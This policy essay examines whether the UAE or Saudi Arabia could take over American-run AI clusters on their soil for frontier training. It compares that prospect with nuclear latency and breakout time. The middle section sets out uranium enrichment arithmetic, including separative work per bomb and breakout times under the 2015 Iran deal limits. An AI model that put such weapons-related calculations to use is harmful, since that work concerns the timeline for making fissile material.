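# American-run AI clusters in the Gulf as latent frontier capability: could a host state take them over, and how fast?

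## The Gulf clusters: what is built, who owns it and who runs it

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) that would rank among the largest outside the United States. Most of the chips are American, mainly from Nvidia, and American companies are due to run several of the sites. The UAE's main project is a campus in Abu Dhabi, which President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled in May 2025. Saudi Arabia is building through Humain, a state-owned company it launched the same month.

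Both countries are host states, meaning that they have clusters of AI chips on their territory. A cluster's operator is the company that runs it day to day and decides which jobs run on it. The operator need not own the chips or the building. A hosted cluster is a large cluster run wholly or partly by a foreign operator. While relations are good, the operator's customers use the cluster. But the host controls the land, the power lines and the courts, and could in principle use the machines for its own purposes, such as training a frontier model (a model about as capable as the best in the world at the time). Whether it could do so in practice, and how fast, is similar to a question strategists have long asked about countries that have no nuclear weapons but could make them quickly. For the Gulf, the answer depends first on what has been built, which at the end of 2026 is much less than one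 would expect from the announcements.

### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications at once, which make up most of an AI model's computation. Nvidia's AI chips are called graphics processing units (GPUs). The GB300 appears repeatedly in the Gulf agreements, and Nvidia sells it in cabinets of 72. A cluster is a large group of AI chips with links fast enough for them to share a single job.

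The clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a very large amount of text and other data and repeatedly making small adjustments to the model's parameters, or weights, to improve its output. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question, and a single request needs only a few chips. The weights are numbers stored in a file. Anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training, so companies guard the file closely. The same chips can do both kinds of work, although a site for inference can use slower links between its cabinets.

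Companies quote the size of a site in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW) because electricity often limits it and because a building outlasts several generations of chip. The power needed per chip varies. In the order that Humain announced in October 2026, 14 MW supplies about 6,000 chips of Nvidia's current generation and 70 MW supplies about 21,000 of the next, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. That is 2.3 kilowatts a chip for the current generation and 3.3 for the next. To compare generations, analysts convert everything into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would do the same arithmetic in the same time.

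### The UAE-US AI Campus and Stargate UAE

The UAE-US AI Campus is a master plan for 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster named after Stargate, the joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build data centres in the United States. Press reports often confuse the campus with Stargate UAE. Andrea Zanon, a business adviser, distinguishes them in an October 2026 opinion piece for The National, where he writes that everything beyond the first phase "remains on paper". He estimates that the UAE's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, out of a national total of about 173. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would use almost three times as much as all those data centres combined, and the full campus would add a quarter to the country's demand.

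G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the Stargate UAE cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, according to the partners' joint announcement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025). G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Terms for the wider campus are looser. It is built by G42 and operated in partnership with "several US companies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The computing is reserved for American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and approved cloud providers, with joint checks on who the customers are.

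Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, the company building the campus. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the chair of the government's council on AI, so the builder and the host state are, for practical purposes, one party. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to American chips.

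It is hard to tell whether any of Stargate UAE is running yet. The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026, and UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* specified the third quarter. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the structures were up and the mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 MW would be online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In September Reuters still reported that the 200 MW was due later in the year. The most recent source, *OpenAI Stargate UAE* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres, is dated 23 November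 2026 and lists the site's current power as 0 MW, with a start around 1 December.

That zero is somewhat uncertain, because Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025. Epoch AI projected the December start from two half-finished buildings in that image, which it compared with a similar, much-delayed building in the emirate of Ajman. This method would miss an unannounced start in the autumn of 2026. However, the partners publicised the earlier steps and seem not to have announced a start by the beginning of December. The first 200 MW is most likely close to completion but not yet in service, with some advanced chips already in the country.

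In June 2026 officials said the campus's first phase would reach 500 MW by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). But Epoch AI's image showed two buildings of 100 MW each and no clear sign of work on more. The officials may have been counting other buildings or dividing the project into phases differently.

The number of chips is also uncertain. Reports commonly give the first 200 MW about 100,000 GB300s, but neither the joint announcement nor OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* contains a count. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* sets out the calculation behind the figure. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a cabinet of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 MW would power about 1,400 cabinets, or roughly 100,000 chips. This assumes that all the power reaches the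 cabinets; if the 200 MW also has to cover cooling, there would be fewer chips. Epoch AI treats the 200 MW as power for computing equipment alone and arrives at 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two and a half for each of 100,000 chips, which is about right for a GB300. The two estimates agree, but both start from the same 200 MW, and nobody outside the project has counted the chips.

Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is eight times the computing for five times the power, presumably because later buildings would receive newer chips. Its notes give a more optimistic date, the third quarter of 2027, if eight more buildings had all been built in parallel starting in December 2025.

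### The war and the plan to disperse the campus

In February 2026 war broke out between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Reuters reported that AWS's services in the region had still not fully recovered six months later. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and was attacked during the war. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeated the threat, extending it to data centres across the region if fighting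 resumed.

The UAE has responded by rethinking the campus. Four of six people with knowledge of the plans told Reuters that the 5 GW would now probably go to a network of data centres across the country. The authorities were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and some underground construction. Facilities for the most sensitive data, including military data, might go inside mountains in the north and north-east. The sources expected the first phase to continue at its current site, with some extra protection. All six spoke anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a decision or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under constant review.

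If the plan goes through, it would change what the campus could do as well as how well it would survive an attack. Large training runs work best with the chips close together, as Zanon points out in The National, so 4 GW in scattered sites would be less useful for training one very large model than 4 GW in one place. Inference would suffer much less, since each request is a small job. The largest single block of capacity in the country would then be Stargate UAE, at 200 MW for now and 1 GW if the partners finish it.

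Saudi Arabia has also been hit. The Houthis attacked Riyadh's main airport on 10 October 2026, killing at least 13 people. The kingdom then postponed its main investment conference, where Humain's chief executive was to speak, until the following year.

### Humain

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Until late 2026 the company belonged to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Since 1 November the fund has held 51 per cent and the state oil company, Saudi Aramco, 49 per cent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain aims to have 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the company now also talks of 1.7 GW in 2027.

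The computing that Humain demonstrably has is small by comparison. In September 2026 it launched a cloud service for Saudi ministries and companies on Nvidia B300 systems inside the kingdom (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*). B300s belong to the same generation as the GB300. The size of that first installation is not public, but Humain's borrowing gives some idea of the scale. In November it signed two loans with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. The smaller pays for about 25 MW of GPUs, and the larger pays for substations and grid connections that could one day serve up to 1 GW.

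Humain's October 2026 agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips. The first 14 MW, about 6,000 B300s for Humain's own cloud, was due to start being installed before the end of the year. The other 70 MW would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, from the middle of 2027, with 50 MW for one American client that Humain has not named and 20 MW for Humain's cloud. The Vera Rubin portion, five-sixths of the planned capacity, still awaits final agreements, according to The National.

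The project with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is bigger and vaguer. In November 2025 the two companies signed a framework agreement for a network of data centres around a "flagship 500 MW+ facility" (HUMAIN, 2025), which would train and run frontier models. Musk announced it at an investment forum in Washington (Bloomberg, *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, 2025). He put the first phase at 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). There is no public evidence that xAI is the unnamed client of October 2026, except that the client's block is the same size. According to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025), the two companies also agreed to work together on Humain's first cluster, about 18,000 GB300s, whose uses would include training xAI's Grok models, and AWS would deploy and manage up to 150,000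 Nvidia GPUs in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh.

Humain's partner at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast within the Neom development, is DataVolt, a Saudi infrastructure company that will own and operate the site. Construction began around the end of August 2026, and six weeks later the Dutch cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of the first 100 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that Nebius is expected to install Nvidia equipment for its own customers, in phases from the end of 2027. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028 for the same 100 MW.

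### Export approvals and the split of the chips

None of this can go ahead without American export approval for the advanced AI chips. On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting conditions. At TrendForce's rate, 35,000 GB300s draw about 68 MW, so G42's allowance would fill about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW if every chip went there. Humain's allowance would cover its first cluster of 18,000 chips and the 6,000 B300s in the October 2026 order, with some left over. It is unclear whether it would cover 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, since each counts for more than one GB300.

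By October 2026 the UAE no longer needed a separate licence for each purchase of advanced American chips, according to Zanon in The National, who says this arrangement runs until about April 2027. The figure of 35,000 may therefore no longer limit what G42 can import.

Much larger numbers circulated when the two governments announced the campus. SemiAnalysis' *AI arrives in the Middle East* described a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, with 20 per cent going to G42 for its own cloud and data centres and the rest to American companies. At TrendForce's rate, that is close to 1 GW of new chips a year. The split comes from reporting and analysis, not the partners' announcements. The November 2025 approvals fell far short of the quota, which is best read as a ceiling that the parties discussed.

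The split also doesn't determine who runs the chips, since an American company could run those in the Emirati share. G42's fifth would be 100,000 chips a year, the same number estimated for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Epoch AI thinks it likely that G42 owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. If so, the first American-run cluster in the country would use the Emirati share. Epoch AI's reading of the export deals also allows for Oracle owning the chips, in which case they would come out of the American share. The partners have not said who owns them.

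### Who owns, who operates and who may rent

The table gives the position for each site at the end of November 2026.

| Site | Building | Chips | Operator | Who may use or rent it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | G42 builds and pays; legal title undisclosed | Undisclosed; probably G42 on Epoch AI's estimate | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI; any others undisclosed | First 200 MW under construction, the rest planned |
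| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus, 4 GW | G42 builds; legal title undisclosed | Undisclosed | American partners, mostly unnamed | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Plan, under revision |
| Humain's own cloud | Undisclosed | Apparently Humain | Humain | Ministries, businesses, AI companies | Running at undisclosed size; 14 MW more on order |
| Block for an American client, 50 MW | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One unnamed American client | Planned for mid-2027, contracts not final |
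| Humain and xAI, 500 MW | Joint development; title undisclosed | Undisclosed | Humain and xAI; division of roles undisclosed | xAI; any others undisclosed | Framework agreement |
| AWS "AI Zone", Riyadh | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | AWS | Undisclosed | Planned |
| Oxagon, first 100 MW | DataVolt | Nebius installs its part; title undisclosed | DataVolt for the site | Nebius's customers for up to 50 MW; the rest undisclosed | Under construction, due 2027 or 2028 |

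The chips column has the most gaps. Who owns the chips matters a good deal in law, because it determines whether a host that took over a cluster would be taking an American company's property or interfering with a tenant's use of Emirati or Saudi property. At Stargate UAE, the host's side owns the building and probably the chips, while the American side runs the cluster. The host's side also supplies the electricity, and two state-backed utilities, Taqa and Ewec, are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centres.

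Humain's cloud and whatever capacity G42 keeps for itself are different because the state-backed company both buys the chips and operates them, and no foreign company decides which jobs run. The November 2025 approvals went to these two companies by name. The only new AI capacity so far known to be working at any of the sites in the table is a small amount of this kind.

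## Nuclear latency, hedging and breakout time

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them quickly from technology it already has. The hardest part of making a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also have civil uses, mainly supplying fuel for power stations, so a country can own one openly and be much closer to a bomb than a country without one.

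### Latency as a length of time

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current level of technology if it chose to. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually build a bomb with no outside help. Many published counts of "nuclear-capable" states measured self-sufficiency and called it latency. Richard Stoll, for example, counted 48 capable states in 1992 by updating an older index of steel, nitric acid, electricity and similar industries and assuming that any state could buy uranium. A later index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago ahead of North Korea in 2001. North Korea scored badly on chemical engineers and nitric acid, although it had already separated plutonium and tested a bomb five years later.

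Sagan's remedy is to look first at fissile material, the scarce ingredient. Fuhrmann (2024) does the same in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of his book *Influence without Arms*. He and a colleague had earlier listed the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, and only 10 of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Their threshold was low, so the list includes both an industrial plant in Japan and a Yugoslav laboratory that could make only small amounts of plutonium. A power reactor alone doesn't count, so the UAE, which runs reactors but has renounced enrichment, lacks latency in this sense.

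### By-product or policy: Japan and Iran

A country can acquire latency without wanting a bomb, because enrichment and reprocessing plants shorten the time to a bomb just as much whatever they were built for. Japan, which has little fuel of its own, built both as part of a large nuclear power industry. Other countries now have a similar motive, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, so some governments are considering their own enrichment plants as insurance against a shortage.

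Hedging, by contrast, is a policy of deliberately keeping the route to a bomb short without taking it. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite (2002/03) used the idea to explain why forecasts in the 1960s that dozens of states would acquire nuclear weapons turned out wrong. Many governments had started towards a bomb and then stopped or held back, and Levite argued that some had kept the option open. He attributed their restraint mostly to the United States, which had created a political climate that discouraged weapons programmes. He also warned that some of these governments might change their minds.

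The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and Japan is the standard example. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nobody has found a Japanese weapons programme. Yet Fuhrmann lists Japan, Brazil, Germany and Spain as countries that have hedged, and he cites a 1999 American intelligence assessment that Japan could make at least a crude bomb within a year. Japanese leaders may value that option, but the power industry would explain the plants even if they didn't.

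Iran's programme is much harder to explain by civil demand. Its one large power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. Iran also built enrichment plants in secret, including one near Qom that American intelligence watched for three years before the United States exposed it in 2009. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, concludes that between 1999 and 2003, and perhaps as late as 2009, Iran was trying to produce weapons-grade material at an undeclared site. If so, Iran was doing more than hedging in those years; it was pursuing a bomb. Its later expansion of enrichment at inspected sites looks more like hedging.

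Outsiders can therefore compare a programme's size with civil demand and check whether the state hides plants or does work with no civil use, such as designing warheads. These signs don't settle what a government intends, and the government may not have decided. Sagan borrows the term "nuclear ambivalence" from the political scientist Itty Abraham for leaders who are divided or unsure about where their programme is going.

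### The separative work for one bomb

Breakout is the step from latent capability to a weapon, taken openly or in secret. Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the state reaches a stated threshold. In the debate over Iran, the threshold was enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants usually separate the two with gas centrifuges, which divide a stream of uranium gas into a slightly richer stream and a slightly poorer one, over and over again. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For a feed of F kilograms that yields P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, the work is

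SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Lowercase p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. Since no material disappears, F = P + T and F·f = P·p + T·t, so the amounts of feed and waste can be calculated from the three concentrations and the amount of product.

The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If Iran starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste, the formula gives about 193 SWU for each kilogram of product, or 5,360 SWU in all. The enrichment would require about six tonnes of natural uranium.

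In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Each does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so together they do about 4,550 SWU a year and would take about 14 months to do 5,360 SWU. Published estimates of the machine's output vary, and at 0.8 or 1.0 SWU a year the time would be 16 or 13 months.

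The time falls sharply if the state already has low-enriched uranium. The agreement let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors. Enriching enough for one bomb from that level takes about 1,460 SWU if the waste is left at the natural concentration, just over a quarter of the work needed from natural uranium. The 5,060 machines could do that in less than four months.

A state can do most of the enrichment work for a bomb while making ordinary reactor fuel, because enrichment consists of removing unwanted atoms and most of them are removed early. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel at 3.67 per cent has 26, and bomb material at 90 per cent has about 0.1. At 60 per cent, the level Iran began producing in 2021, only about 2 per cent of the work is left.

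### How the 2015 limits added up to a year

The American negotiators worked backwards from a target breakout time of about a year, which they thought would give other governments time to notice and respond with sanctions or force. The two main quantities they could bargain over were the number of centrifuges and the stock of low-enriched uranium. Before the agreement Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them running, and enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs. American officials put its breakout time at two to three months.

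The agreement capped the stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That contains about 203 kg of uranium, whereas enriching enough for a bomb entirely from 3.67 per cent material would take about 840 kg. Iran could have made about a quarter of a bomb's worth from the permitted stock, using roughly 350 SWU, and would have needed about 4,060 SWU more to make the rest from natural uranium. The table shows how this changes the breakout time, again assuming 0.9 SWU per machine per year.

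| Starting material | Centrifuges | Work for one bomb (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,060 | 5,360 | 14 months |
| Permitted stock, then natural uranium | 5,060 | 4,420 | Just under 12 months |
| Ample 3.67 per cent uranium | 5,060 | 1,460 | Just under 4 months |
| Permitted stock, then natural uranium | 19,000 | 4,420 | 3 months |
| Ample 3.67 per cent uranium | 19,000 | 1,460 | 1 month |

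Neither limit alone would have kept Iran a year from breakout. Breakout would have taken under four months with fewer machines but the old stock, and three months with a small stock but all 19,000 machines. The calculation slightly overstates the plant's speed, since it assumes that every machine runs all year and that operators lose no time rearranging them for higher enrichment. On the other hand, Iran stored its surplus machines and could have reinstalled some, which would have shortened the breakout time, though inspectors monitored the storage and would probably have noticed.

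The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because the limit on centrifuges was to last ten years and the limit on the enriched uranium stockpile fifteen. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits.

### What breakout time leaves out

A state that takes a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb still has to turn it into metal, design and build a weapon, and, if it wants to be sure the weapon works, test it. *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 book by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues that Sagan discusses, estimated that an advanced country that already had fissile material could do all this within a year if it worked on the steps in parallel. Robert Harney and colleagues, whose 2006 study Sagan also reviews, divided the work of making a first uranium bomb into 196 tasks and concluded that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would need 216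 weeks, about four years. Sagan thinks this estimate could be much too long because it assumes that a new nuclear state would follow American testing and safety practices and would have done no secret work beforehand.

Breakout time also depends on what the state wants to build. Outside observers often say that Japan could have nuclear weapons in six months to a year. According to Sagan, Japanese officials reportedly estimated three to five years in an internal government study after North Korea's 2006 test. Their estimate covered a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough to fit on a missile. Both estimates may be right, since a crude device would take less time than the beginnings of a usable deterrent.

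Detection can matter more than either. Breakout time is counted from a government's decision to break out, but other countries can respond only once they notice. The Washington Institute distinguishes an overt breakout from a "sneak-out" at an undeclared plant and a "creep-out", in which a state slowly builds up capacity at inspected sites until a dash becomes easy. Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried to sneak out, and others caught each of them before it succeeded. A long breakout time at known plants gives little protection if there is an unknown one. During a creep-out, the breakout time shrinks before the state has clearly broken out.

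Finally, the arithmetic assumes that everyone is competent and wants the project to succeed. Historical programmes were often slower. A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Sagan praises for including the failures, found that 18 countries had been interested in centrifuge enrichment and seven had produced significant amounts of material, after an average of 14 years. Fuhrmann, who has updated the figures, says Iran took 21 years to reach a large plant. These are times to acquire latency, which is the slow part, but crash programmes by states that already had some of the technology could fail too. Saddam Hussein ordered one in August 1990, after invading Kuwait, and wanted a bomb by April 1991, but never got one. In Egypt in the 1960s, President Nasser gave his nuclear programme little money, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival.

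Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera". Engineers have still tried to develop one. The thesis *Nuclear Weapons Latency* defines latency as the expected time to a deliverable weapon, given a state's technical position and intentions. A single figure would hide whether a state is slow because it lacks equipment or because it is not trying to move quickly. A breakout time is more useful when accompanied by its assumptions about what the state starts with, what it is trying to reach, and how hard it is trying.

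### What latency does for a state that has it

A state may benefit from latency without ever building a bomb. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would start making atomic weapons if anyone attacked it. The threat was somewhat credible because Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility. Fuhrmann calls this latent nuclear deterrence and describes three versions. A state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if attacked, as Kukoč did. It can threaten to build one during the war and use it. Or it can let its enemies suspect that it already has a bomb, as some American commanders feared of Iraq in 1991.

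Delay weakens all three, because an attacker might win the war or destroy the plants before the bomb is ready. Building nuclear weapons is also expensive and invites sanctions, so enemies may not believe that a state would do it over a small dispute. The programme might also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps identified 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on another country's nuclear plants.

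Fuhrmann nevertheless thinks latency can deter under certain conditions. The state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its enemies know about, and it must face a threat serious enough to justify building a bomb. If it deters by threatening to build one, it must also convince others that it will hold back as long as they leave it alone, because the threat gives them no reason to do so if they expect it to build the bomb anyway.

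The same problem comes up in bargaining. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) studied states that had used their nuclear programmes to extract concessions from the United States, and found a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. If a state has too little, its threat to build a bomb isn't credible, and if it has too much, Washington doubts that a concession will stop the programme. In a later book, Volpe (2023) finds that the tactic won concessions from superpowers for some states but failed for many others. Fuhrmann is more optimistic about states with advanced programmes. He argues that they can still reassure others by keeping to the NPT and avoiding work on explosives or test sites.

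Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, are the most sceptical. They compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". States with enrichment or reprocessing plants were no less likely to be the target of violent disputes and more likely to face American sanctions. Mehta and Whitlark inferred that the latency the 2015 nuclear agreement left Iran would do the country more harm than good.

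Fuhrmann's earlier statistical work with his colleague had suggested the opposite. They examined pairs of states year by year from 1945 to 2000 to see whether one started a militarised dispute with the other. With other factors at their average values, a dispute was nearly 40 per cent less likely if the potential target had latency but no bomb. This held after they controlled for active weapons programmes. States with latency also seemed at first to start more disputes, but that link disappeared under the same control. The disagreement with Mehta and Whitlark is probably due in part to what each pair counted. A militarised dispute can be only a threat or show of force, whereas Mehta and Whitlark looked at violent disputes.

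Selection effects are a bigger difficulty for both results, because states don't acquire enrichment plants at random. The Netherlands and Japan are rich, have American protection and run plants for their power industries. Few countries would have attacked them even without the plants, so including such states makes latency look like a good deterrent. Iraq and Iran built plants partly because they had dangerous enemies, so including them makes latency look as if it provokes conflict. Statistical controls for wealth, alliances and rivalry help, but with only 31 countries they leave few comparable cases.

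The observable cases are also a biased sample. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a large programme, so the states that reached an advanced stage are partly those that nobody stopped. Volpe's evidence comes from states that chose to bargain, presumably because they thought they could succeed. Researchers can find records of sanctions and air strikes, but rarely of attacks that a government quietly decided against. Fuhrmann accepts that the earlier studies may not establish cause and effect, and his book combines statistical methods designed to identify causes with twenty case studies. For now, there is better evidence that latency brings pressure than that it brings safety, though some of that difference may arise because pressure is easier to observe.

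### Two questions about a latent capability

How short a state's breakout time is and whether a short time makes breakout more likely are separate questions. Breakout time depends mostly on materials, machines and skill, and the Iranian calculation shows that outsiders can estimate it usefully if they are clear about the threshold. Whether a state breaks out depends on what its government wants, and a short breakout time is weak evidence of that. Japan, for example, has been within perhaps a year of a crude bomb for decades and has not built one.

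There are still reasons to expect a connection. Sagan points out that latency helps officials who favour a bomb, because they can argue that building one would be easy. It also means that a leader who wants one might get it during a short time in power. Jo and Gartzke found that states with more latent capability were more likely to start weapons programmes, although their index ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea. Other statistical work finds that latency makes states more likely both to start a weapons programme and to abandon one, perhaps because they know they could restart it easily.

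Whether a government comes to feel threatened seems to matter more. Fuhrmann notes that China's push for the bomb followed its confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1954–55, that India's explosives project followed its war with China and the first Chinese test, and that Iran's weapons work began during its war with Iraq. China and India had little latency when they were first threatened. A short breakout time probably matters most when a government has just gained a reason to want a bomb, because the remaining delay then determines whether others can still stop it.

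Of the 31 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, 21 never acquired nuclear weapons, but that total does not show how many chose restraint. The 21 include countries that had no interest in a bomb, countries that wanted one and gave it up under American pressure, and Iraq, which lost a war before it could finish.

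## What latent capability means for AI compute

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) have already applied the idea of latency from nuclear strategy to AI, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They argue that European countries can't afford to compete at the AI frontier but would be vulnerable if they suddenly lost access to the best systems. They recommend "AI latency", in which Europe would not build a frontier model but would keep the means to produce a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. Their nuclear example is Japan, which has a civil nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium.

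### AI latency as insurance for Europe

The strategy has five elements. First, a permanent laboratory would adapt open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run or retrain because their developers publish the weights. It would train these models further for particular uses (fine-tuning) and train smaller models to imitate larger ones (distillation). Singapore already does similar work in its SEA-LION programme. Second, governments would pay for datasets and for shared computing power on their own soil. Third, they would build a workforce that understands every stage of making a model. Fourth, ministries would practise switching between model providers. Fifth, the participating states would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, and on a joint response modelled on NATO's mutual-defence clause.

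Latency here is a form of resilience. Ward-Jackson and McBride say it would also act as a deterrent, but they don't explain how. Presumably a supplier gains less by cutting off a customer who can replace it. They don't discuss clusters run by foreign companies, and they seem to assume that the states in the scheme control the compute they would need.

They also don't specify how fast "quickly" is or how good "good enough" is. The second is contentious. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy writer Leicht argues that small differences between AI systems may decide who wins in business and strategy, much as trading firms spend enormous sums to gain microseconds. If he is right, a second-rate model would not keep European firms competitive. But for a country that has lost access altogether, the alternative to a second-rate model is none, and the lower standard seems reasonable for keeping public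 services running.

Only the second of the five elements involves chips. A hosted cluster could supply that part of latent frontier capability, but the host would still need the data, the engineers and experience in adapting models.

Nobody appears to have applied the term "latency" to hosted clusters before. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The borrowed concepts she describes include deterrence, arms control, inspections and non-proliferation, but not latency or hedging. Writers on the Gulf have raised the underlying worry in other words. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions that the hosts could "try to seize control of the chips". Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states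 may acquire leverage over American decisions that would be hard to undo.

The term "breakout" appears in work on AI, but with a different meaning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists breakout times among the open questions for agreements that limit AI. In that paper, the state that breaks out is a party to the agreement and uses its own chips.

### Four parameters

Latent compute means chips that a state does not now use for frontier training but could turn to it within a stated time. A usable claim about it has to specify four things: whose chips the state would use, what model it is aiming for, how long it would take, and whose opposition it would have to overcome. For a training run they fit into one formula:

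T = d + F / (N·r·u)

T is the breakout time. F is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train the target model. N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each can do per second, and u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice. The delay d is the time the state needs to get the machines working on its own job. Opposition mostly lengthens d, although an operator that disabled some chips would also reduce N. The formula covers only computing, and a state without good engineers would have a low u or no successful run.

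Epoch AI estimates the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at 253,000 H100-equivalents. The 6,000 B300s that Humain has ordered for its own cloud come to about 15,000 at the same conversion rate per chip. The Stargate cluster would be about seventeen times as large, but American companies are due to operate it, whereas Humain would operate its own. Someone who says that "the Gulf" could train a frontier model can therefore count the American-run chips to make the claim sound alarming, then exclude them when challenged.

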